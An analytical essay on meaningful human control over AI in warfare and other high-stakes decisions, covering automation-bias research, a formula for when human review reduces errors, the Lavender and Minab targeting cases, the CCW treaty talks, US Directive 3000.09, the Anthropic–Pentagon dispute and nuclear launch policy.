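Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the weapons debate in 2013. It used "meaningful" to rule out an operator who presses the fire button whenever a computer prompts it, with no idea whether the prompt is right. In a 2016 paper for the Geneva talks, the group listed what such control requires: predictable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, human judgement in time to intervene, and accountability afterwards.

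In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the phrase more exactly by setting two conditions, tracking and tracing. A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts those reasons depend on. It meets the tracing condition if at least one person involved in designing or operating it understands what it can do and recognises their own responsibility for its effects. A ship's gun that fires by itself, but only at missiles, could meet both conditions without anybody watching. Having an operator at every screen does not guarantee that a system meets either condition. Tracking is hard to test, though, because someone has to list the relevant reasons in advance, and failures often happen in situations nobody anticipated.

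The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, first issued in 2012, uses a looser phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have explained that an officer can exercise this judgement by deciding when, where and why to launch a weapon, without steering it by hand. At the Geneva talks in March 2026 the US delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Good faith is a weak standard because an officer who sincerely trusts a faulty system would meet it.

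The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS uses both terms, in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase resolves little, but the draft also lists measures, which are more useful. Under these, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon can make by itself. They should also be able to switch it off in time, train its operators, and guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Just before the group adopted its final report in September, Turkey stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control, according to a United Nations transcript.

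Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of civilian AI systems that the Act calls high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For software that identifies people at a distance, such as face recognition, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Under Article 26, a hospital or company that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. Neither article sets a minimum time for considering a case.

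### Five conditions

Words like "meaningful", "appropriate" and "effective" let everyone sign the same text and then do different things, so an inspector needs something more specific to check. Most of what these terms require of a human reviewer comes down to five testable conditions.

- Information: the reviewer can see evidence that did not come from the machine. An inspector can hand her cases where the machine's summary contradicts the original evidence and see whether she could have noticed.
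- Time: she has roughly as long as a competent person would need to judge the case without the machine. Computer logs usually show how long she took.
- Competence: she can do the task herself. Her employer can test this by switching the machine off now and then.
- Authority: if she says no, the action stops, and she does not need anybody else's agreement.
- A real option to refuse: saying no does not cost her a promotion or put her behind on a quota. An inspector can count refusals and find out what happened to the people who made them.

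A person can have the authority to overrule a machine but in practice be unable to do so. For example, a doctor who reviews claims for an insurer may have full authority to approve a treatment and still be unable to use it if her employer expects her to settle each claim in seconds. If reviewers almost never overrule the machine over thousands of cases, that is a warning sign that nobody is reviewing its work, unless the machine is almost perfect.

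### When review reduces errors

Even a reviewer who meets all five conditions can make results worse, because she will sometimes overrule a machine that was right. Suppose the machine gets a share e of its cases wrong. The reviewer catches and corrects a share d of those errors, but she also wrongly overturns a share f of the correct outputs. The errors that remain are the ones she missed, e(1 − d), plus the ones she created, (1 − e)f. The final error rate is therefore:

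e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Review helps only when this is smaller than e, which means that f has to be smaller than ed/(1 − e).

The triage program imagined earlier got 4% of its 10,000 cases wrong, or 400. If a reviewer corrects half of those errors, 200 remain. If she also wrongly overturns 3% of the 9,600 correct outputs, she adds 288 errors, for a total of 488, or 4.9%, which is worse than the program alone. If she wrongly overturns only 1%, she adds 96, and the total falls to 296, or 3.0%. The break-even rate for wrongly overturning correct outputs is just under 2.1%.

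In other words, she reduces errors only if she is more than 24 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one. If the program improves and errs in only 1% of cases, she must be more than 99 times as likely. The reviewer who overturned 1% of correct outputs and brought errors down from 4% to 3% would now raise them from 1% to about 1.5%, although she is working as well as before. So a hospital that tested its reviewers last year cannot assume that they still reduce errors after a software update.

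The formula gives every error equal weight, but in war some errors are worse than others. Suppose the 10,000 outputs are recommendations to strike, and 400 of the targets are civilians. The reviewer who overturns 3% of correct outputs spares 200 of those civilians and lets 288 fighters go. Total errors go up, but most people would still want her to review the strikes.

The formula also has no bearing on whether a human being ought to weigh every death. Someone who believes one should can consistently want a human reviewer even if the reviewer adds errors, but has to accept those errors openly.

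### What people do when they check machines

Studies have found that people often miss a machine's errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right. The instruments showed both groups everything they needed. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it missed the event about 41% of the time, compared with about 3% for students without an aid.

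Professionals do better, but not by as much as one would hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%, so even they had a d below one half in the formula. Software in a clinic is wrong much less often, which leaves fewer errors to catch, but people who have not seen an error for weeks stop looking for one.

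Training does not remove the problem. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave written cases to 44 doctors who had done 20 hours of training in the use of AI, and let them consult advice from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put mistakes into some of the advice. That group scored about 73% on their diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others. The trial was small, and the doctors had no real patients who could contradict the chatbot.

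People can also rely too little on AI. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal et al., 2023) found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own impressions, so access to the AI did not improve their accuracy on average. The paper concluded that giving a scan to either the radiologist or the AI is usually better than having them work on it together.

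Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found a broader version of this result when they pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, and where the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance. The experiments date from 2023 or earlier, and models have since overtaken people at many more tasks, so adding a person probably lowers performance more often now. There are exceptions, such as the ScreenTrustCAD trial, where adding a radiologist to the AI raised the number of cancers found.

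Reviewers can also lose the skill that makes them useful. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% after. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the drop. If the doctors did lose skill, they lost it within months. That would undermine the competence condition in particular, since hospitals rely on doctors to catch what the AI misses.

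Ben Green drew on such evidence in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a study of 41 policies. He found that they mostly require people to do things that people cannot reliably do, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. He thinks such policies are worse than useless, because a promise of human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty tool and to blame the official who used it. He would first require the agency to show that the tool suits the decision and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then have the public review the case. This seems right, although an agency could argue that it can't test its reviewers until it has a tool for them to review.

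### Lavender

The best-known accusation of token human review concerns the Israeli army's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described a system called Lavender in +972 Magazine, citing six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, Lavender suggested people to attack, whereas Habsora suggests buildings. It rated most of Gaza's residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It looked for traits it had learned from data on known members, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a militant or changing phones often. In the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 people.

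Staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. After that, the officers said, the army no longer required them to examine the intelligence behind each name. One said he spent 20 seconds on each target and approved dozens a day, with "zero added-value as a human". Officers mainly checked that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in those roles. Another program signalled when the man had gone home, and the army often bombed him there with his family. They said that early in the war the army was willing to kill 15 or 20 civilians for a junior militant.

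The army disputes the central claims. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether somebody is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence sources. It also said that analysts must examine every target independently and that officers weigh the expected harm to civilians for each strike. Records of how long each approval took would settle much of this, but only the army would have them. The officers described their own conduct unflatteringly, which makes it less likely that they invented their accounts. Because they are anonymous, though, it is unclear how typical their units were.

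If the officers are right, the review was close to worthless as a check on identity. Checking that a target is male catches the women whom Lavender marked by mistake but none of the men. If a tenth of the 37,000 people on the list were wrongly marked, that is 3,700 people, though the army did not attack everyone on the list. One officer defended the system by saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is Arkin's argument, from someone who was there, and it deserves weight. It is a reason to let software search for suspects, but it does not explain why a person should take only 20 seconds to approve a death.

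### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths, has identified by name 157 people who died there, including 123 children, none older than 13. American officials have told reporters that the missiles were American, but the US government has not formally accepted responsibility.

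The fullest account of how the school became a target comes from a Bloomberg investigation that drew on more than two dozen current and former US officials, summarised in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. The school stood on land that once belonged to a naval unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 some American analysts noticed the changes and recorded them in a system that did not feed the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military. The site was entered into the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence sources and helps commanders choose targets, and was among the targets recommended for the first day of strikes.

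The military missed several chances to catch the mistake. Staff had reviewed the building more than once without correcting the database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. An additional check on the underlying intelligence was optional, and it is unclear whether anyone did it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and the team at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had shrunk from ten people to one. No specialist in preventing civilian harm looked at the site. The officials also told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming first strike had left less time to finalise targets.

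Accounts differ on how much the software was to blame. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff relied on Maven too much and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir has reportedly since changed the software to look for such problems. In March, former military officials quoted in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) had blamed the people who compile target lists years in advance. They thought AI would probably have caught the error by comparing old images with new ones or by searching the internet.

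These accounts can be reconciled, since all of them describe a wrong record that nobody compared with the site as it was in 2026. The staff thought the software was checking the record, and the company says that was never the software's job. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition is meant to exclude this situation, in which nobody who understood what the system did and did not do was taking responsibility for the check. Their tracking condition also failed, because the commanders presumably did not want to bomb a school, but the process responded to the record instead of the building.

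A UN fact-finding mission reached a harsher conclusion in September. It found that American forces had relied on unverified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission called the strike indiscriminate, found reasonable grounds to consider it a war crime, and judged that the US had acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. If the mission is right about the intelligence, someone was considering this particular site shortly before the attack, which makes it harder to blame the strike on an old entry in a long list.

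The Pentagon's findings could resolve some of this. Officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been effectively complete for months, but the Pentagon had not released it by 26 November (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). President Trump said in July that he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

People approved the Minab strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans kept the final authority (Chennamkulath, 2026, *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*). The strike would therefore satisfy a rule that requires only that a human decide.

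### What makes control real, and what it costs

American rules for medical laboratories show that governments can regulate a reviewer's working conditions. In the 1980s, laboratories rushed technicians through cervical smears, and some women died of cancers that the technicians had missed. Federal rules now limit a technician to 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, which allows nearly five minutes per slide. Laboratories must also re-examine at least a tenth of the cases that technicians judge normal. These rules require more technicians and make tests more expensive.

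The same calculation can be done for air strikes. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. If two people had each spent half an hour on every target, working separately, the review would have taken 1,000 hours, or one day's work for 125 people. An army that can fire that many missiles can assign that many people to check its targets. The review would not have had to delay the attack, because buildings like the one in Minab were on lists long before the war and officers could have checked them in advance. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, made a similar point to Bloomberg when she distinguished planned targets from those that troops find during a fight.

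A limit on cases constrains armies more during a long campaign, because it stops the software from producing targets faster than people can judge them. Armies will see that as a military loss, but it may be smaller than they expect. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the Pentagon that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with winning.

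Requiring a reviewer to spend half an hour instead of 20 seconds doesn't help if she sees only the file that misled the machine. Someone reviewing the Minab site from old images would have had little reason to object, however long she looked. Besides spending a minimum time, reviewers need to be required to check a source the machine did not use, such as a current photograph or a map that civilians use. Minimum times also can't apply when a missile is already heading for a ship, so any rule needs exceptions for defence against an immediate attack, and commanders will be tempted to stretch them.

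Another safeguard is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded their judgement first took no longer, and they were less likely to agree with the AI both when it was right and when it was wrong. Both d and f in the formula went up, so the method helps only where the machine errs often enough, or where wrongly following it is much worse than wrongly ignoring it. The second condition holds for strikes on people but may not hold for routine scans.

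None of these rules helps an employer who does not know how well its reviewers perform. Airports insert false images of guns and knives into luggage scans to keep staff alert and measure how many weapons they miss. A hospital or an army could plant wrong recommendations to test its reviewers. The army would have to take great care that no planted target ever reached a pilot, and reviewing planted cases would take time away from real ones.

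The last check is an investigation after the event. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on preventing civilian deaths, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is not whether a human or a machine decides but "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Armies have a poor record of doing this. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the 2019 raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor said that he and the two friends who died were farm workers driving home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Shabibi argues that there is no evidence that Maven has reduced harm to civilians. A rise in deaths after its introduction does not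 show that it caused them, since the fighting also changed, but nobody can estimate e or d for a targeting system without honest investigations.

Where events move too fast for any review, people have to exercise control beforehand, through limits like those in the Geneva draft. A ship's crew can set its gun to fire only at fast objects coming towards the ship, within a certain distance, during the hour when they expect an attack. The crew will then have more control over what is hit than an officer who approves a name every 20 seconds. These limits also reduce the ship's protection, because the gun won't fire at a slow drone and will be off if the attack comes an hour late.

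## The law on autonomous weapons and nuclear launch

Most of the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, predates autonomous weapons, and it has no rule written for them. A ship's crew that limits its gun before switching it to automatic may do so out of prudence or because the law requires it. Governments have disagreed for more than a decade about whether the law needs a rule for autonomous weapons. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years on a text that may or may not be legally binding.

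### The rules that already apply

Governments agree that humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons, as bdnews24 (2026) reported from the March talks in Geneva. Much of that law is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. Under the rule of distinction, armies may attack only fighters and military objects. Under the rule of proportionality, they may not launch an attack expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Planners must also take precautions by doing everything feasible to check that a target is military, choosing weapons and methods that spare civilians, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be protected.

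These duties are hard to apply to a weapon that searches for its own targets. Suppose a commander sends a drone to hunt for army trucks along thirty kilometres of road for six hours. Before launch she can find out roughly how many civilians use the road, but she cannot know that in the fourth hour a truck will stop beside a queue at a petrol station. Whether she has obeyed the rule of proportionality depends partly on what counts as the attack. If the whole patrol is one attack, she may have complied by weighing the expected harm at launch. If each shot is a separate attack, nobody weighed the harm expected from firing at that truck. The protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which fits either reading.

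The duty to call off an attack raises a similar problem, because a drone that has lost its radio link cannot receive the order. Defenders of the weapons answer that nobody can recall an artillery shell either, and that the law requires only what is feasible. Both points are true, but a shell is in the air for about a minute and the drone for six hours, and the commander chose to send a weapon she could not call back.

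Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The state's own lawyers do this review, the state doesn't have to publish it, and only a minority of the protocol's members are known to have a regular procedure for it. A review can also become outdated, because a software update can change how a weapon picks targets after the lawyers have approved it.

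Under the Martens clause, named after the diplomat who proposed it in 1899, people remain protected where no treaty applies by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Some campaigners argue that wide public revulsion at autonomous weapons is therefore a legal reason against them. Many governments read the clause more modestly, as a reminder that customary law still applies. In 1996 the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective way of dealing with fast-changing military technology, but could not conclude that using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in every circumstance. The clause is therefore unlikely to settle whether autonomous weapons are lawful.

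The United States, Israel and Turkey never joined Additional Protocol I. Its core rules on distinction and proportionality still bind them as customary law, but whether Article 36 also binds them is disputed. The United States has reviewed its weapons since the 1970s under its own policy.

### Whether those rules are enough

Russia and the United States argue that existing law suffices. The best argument for their view is that using a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians is already illegal among civilians, while a ban would also forbid lawful weapons that can tell them apart and might do less harm than the alternatives. Russia went further at a preparatory meeting in September 2026. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate said that there was no convincing argument for new restrictions,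 that the weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should decide for itself what form human control should take. Israel has long made similar arguments.

One reply is that the existing rules place duties on states and individuals but not on machines. Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the talks, told bdnews24 that some governments want new rules for this reason. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because the officer who launches the weapon still has her duties. But it is hard to show that she failed in them when she could not have known what the weapon would find.

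The ICRC makes a better argument in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which proposes restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Existing law distinguishes these from civilian objects that become lawful targets through their use. A civilian bus, for example, becomes a lawful target if soldiers are using it and stops being one when they get off. A weapon searching for tanks will seldom be wrong about whether a tank is a military object, but one searching for a particular bus can be right that it is a lawful target at noon and wrong an hour later, even if its sensors are working properly.

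The ICRC would also ban the use of autonomous weapons against people outright. Its proposed wording covers any weapon triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose stored target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not risk killing civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A soldier's status can change in a second. This argument depends on what machines can do, and Russia could answer that a better machine might notice a raised hand. The ICRC presents its proposals as additions to existing humanitarian law, which concedes something to the governments that see no such prohibition there now.

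Even governments content with the existing rules admit that they do not know how some of those rules apply. The American delegate told the same September meeting that the group had run out of time on how humanitarian law governs the use of these weapons, and on when a modified weapon needs a new review. France also listed reviews of modified weapons as unfinished. Even if the law is sufficient, an army will apply the reading that suits it when states have not agreed on what the law requires.

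### Police

Outside war, human rights law applies and is much stricter. A soldier may lawfully kill a sleeping enemy soldier, but a police officer may not kill a sleeping murderer, because officers may use force only when absolutely necessary, as a last resort. The UN's 1990 principles on police firearms allow intentional killing only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life.

So a police officer has to judge what a person is about to do and whether anything short of shooting would stop it, and may never shoot someone only for belonging to a category. A machine that recognised a wanted man's face and fired would break the rule even if it had the right man. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, said in 2018 that states should not develop or field autonomous weapons, in war or peace, unless they have established that the use respects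 the right to life. The ICRC thinks using autonomous weapons against people in policing would "likely be incompatible" with human rights law. It also worries that weapons developed for armies will reach police forces and criminals. The UN human rights office has given a similar warning about armed groups, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

The CCW deals with armed conflict, so the treaty talks do little about autonomous weapons used outside it. Most of what the diplomats are writing would not apply to a border force that uses a sentry gun in peacetime.

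### What the experts agreed in September

The consensus report of 4 September 2026 is the first detailed text on these weapons that all the governments in the talks have accepted. According to in den Bosch's summary, the report describes the weapons, affirms that humanitarian law and related prohibitions apply, and requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance. It also includes measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, based on the requirement that people can understand the weapon's expected effects, and ends with a part on responsibility and accountability. France described the approach as two-tiered, prohibiting some weapons and regulating others.

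The prohibitions change the law less than they might seem to. One in the July draft, which the ICRC particularly wanted to keep, forbade using a weapon when nobody could anticipate and limit its effects as humanitarian law requires. Using such a weapon was already unlawful, so the prohibition takes away no right that armies had. An agreed statement of it still has some value, because lawyers reviewing a weapon can see from it which question to ask.

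Much of the practical detail was cut from the text in the last days. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that removed references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and narrowed the text from international law as a whole to humanitarian law. In den Bosch had already dropped a paragraph on manufacture and other matters, according to a United Nations transcript. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken states' existing duties. He left the choice between them to future negotiations.

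Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked delegates to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The chair, the United States and Turkey all later used the phrase "control and human judgment", in which "human" applies only to judgment. Human Rights Watch had also asked delegates to keep an assurance that only a human could change a weapon's targets and the limits of its mission. After the delegates adopted the report by consensus, France listed limits on a weapon's power to change its own mission among the elements still missing.

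According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said before the adoption that it understood every "must" in the text as a reference to duties a state already has, which differ for countries outside Additional Protocol I. It also repeated that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding treaty. Austria's delegate, by contrast, thought enough remained in the text to start negotiating, though he or she complained that a few governments had forced fundamental changes at the last minute.

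China's position is harder to classify. It welcomed the report and told the September meeting that it supports developing rules within the convention. For years it has favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, which seems closer to Austria's position than to Russia's. But the weapons it has described as unacceptable are lethal, operate without human intervention at any stage, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and evolve by themselves. Few militaries would want such weapons, so China could sign that ban and give up very little.

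### The Review Conference in November

In October 2026 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The vote had 163 states in favour, with the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea against, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). The number in favour had hardly changed since the previous year, when the General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) passed by 164 votes to 6, but the United States had supported the first such resolution in 2023.

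These UN General Assembly resolutions are not binding, so a vote for one commits a state to little. By September, only 76 states had said they were ready to start negotiations in Geneva. Seventy of them belonged to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a majority of its 128 members, but the CCW makes decisions by consensus.

The CCW's members held their Seventh Review Conference from 16 to 20 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. Campaigners wanted a one-year deadline, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The talks ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November with a weaker agreement. The group of experts has two years to elaborate an instrument and will recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according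 to Anews. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", the conference president, Julien Thoeni, said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

Accounts of who prevented a stronger mandate differ in emphasis:

- Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* attributes the weakening of the outcome to Russia, whose objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of formal meetings. It names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules, against about 100 countries in favour.
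- The Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), reports activists blaming military powers including Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language, but attributing the obstruction during the week largely to Russia.
- The Guardian, as retold by the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, describes Russia dragging out the talks and the United States as merely not supporting binding rules.
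- An unsigned item that appeared before the talks ended, HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, has Russia objecting to the presence of observers such as the European Union, and Washington proposing a timetable of five years. It is the weakest of these sources, and its headline turned out to be premature.

All the accounts describe Russia as obstructing and the United States as opposed to a binding treaty, and they disagree mainly about how much the American position mattered. This is hard to determine because, under a consensus rule, a government that dislikes a proposal can stay quiet while another blocks it, and because much of the wrangling took place in informal meetings. One clue is that the result resembles what the American delegate had asked for in September, a mandate of several years with time for detailed legal and technical work. Russia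 also gave some ground, since it had wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. There has been some progress since the previous Review Conference, in 2021, which according to Human Rights Watch gave the experts ten days to consider proposals and elaborate "possible measures". The experts now have to write an instrument, but in 2028 any one of the 128 members will still be able to refuse it.

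### The American rules

With no treaty, national rules matter most, and the United States has published more of its own than other military powers have. The main one is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon rewrote in January 2023. It contains the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and requires realistic testing, training, legal review and safeguards against a weapon that keeps attacking after its operators want it to stop.

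Most autonomous weapons need extra approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree each time. Some weapons are exempt, including human-supervised guns that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles. The exemption does not cover weapons that select people as targets. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

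The directive does not require a person to approve each strike, although many people believe it keeps a human in the loop. It bans no type of weapon, not even one that hunts for people. It is an internal policy that a defense secretary can replace, though Congress has asked for notice of changes. No American statute prohibits autonomous weapons. The directive does ensure that identifiable officials sign for a weapon, which partly answers Sparrow's worry that nobody would be responsible.

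In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to add a clause to its AI contracts within 180 days allowing it to put the software to any lawful use. A supplier that accepts the clause cannot keep its own list of forbidden uses. Military use of the software then depends on the law and the directive, neither of which forbids a fully autonomous weapon.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

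Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and refused the new terms because it wanted to keep excluding two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In a statement on 26 February 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine are vital and that fully autonomous ones may prove necessary for national defence. But he argued that AI models are not yet reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving their reliability.

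Pentagon officials replied that they had no intention of using AI for either purpose. They objected to a private company having a say in military operations. Aircraft makers do not choose which targets their aircraft bomb, and voters can remove a government that misuses weapons but not Amodei. A supplier whose terms forbid a lawful use might also withdraw its software in the middle of a war, or argue over whether a particular drone counts as fully autonomous while soldiers wait.

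This argument has force, although the two positions were close enough that each side could ask why the other would not put its assurance in writing. Aircraft makers do tell buyers what an aircraft cannot safely do, and Amodei made the same kind of point about autonomous weapons. A company is also free not to sell, and the Pentagon was free to buy from another supplier. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours after the talks with Anthropic collapsed.

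On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage or spy on military systems. Anthropic sued in two courts in March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, issued a preliminary injunction suspending the measures challenged in her court, finding that the government was likely punishing the company unlawfully for its public criticism. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under a different statute and scheduled arguments for May. Neither order was a final judgment or addressed whether the military may use autonomous weapons.

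The limits in OpenAI's agreement depend on the wording of the rules it refers to. According to the terms the company published, the military will not use its AI to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgement but not human control of each strike, so the clause may exclude very little, and the Pentagon could weaken it further by rewriting the directive. OpenAI says its technical safeguards and its own staff add protection. Even if they do, one company's promise is a poor substitute for a law, because the military could switch to another supplier with a capable model.

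### Nuclear launch

Governments have found it easier to agree on AI in nuclear launch decisions than on autonomous drones. The 2022 American Nuclear Posture Review committed the country to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. In December 2024 Congress made it national policy that AI must not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out those decisions, but it created no offence. A 2023 bill by Senator Ed Markey and others would have denied federal money to any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but that Congress did not pass it.

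In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not a treaty and has no means of verification, but it was the first such agreement between the two countries. Both gave up little by making it, because neither has an interest in letting a machine start a nuclear war.

A few strategists see an advantage in automation. An enemy that could destroy Washington before the president could respond might be tempted to try, and a system certain to retaliate would remove that temptation. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued on these grounds that the United States might need an automated response system. The Soviet Union built something close to one, known as Perimeter, although by most accounts a small crew in a bunker still had to make the final decision.

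The usual example given for keeping a human in nuclear launch decisions is an incident at a Soviet warning centre in September 1983. Satellite data indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real first strike would involve far more than five and reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. A system that retaliated on a satellite warning alone would have started a war, but a rule requiring a human decision would have helped only if the human had a reason to doubt the warning.

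The pledges cover the decision to launch, but not the warnings, summaries and options that inform it, where AI is more likely to be used. A president may have ten minutes or less to decide. One who relies on a single machine's account of an attack is no better able to catch its errors than an officer who reviews a target using the same file that misled the software.

In 2025 the General Assembly considered a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. It passed its committee stage by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. United Nations records show that Britain and France also voted against it in the Assembly, where the count was 118 to 9. The United States, Britain and France had all promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear launches.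 Their votes suggest that nuclear powers prefer to word such promises themselves, and are not evidence that these three want automated launch.

### Do bans fail because rivals cheat?

Opponents of a weapons treaty often argue that honest countries would obey it while their enemies secretly built the weapons. Two earlier bans give some evidence on whether this happens.

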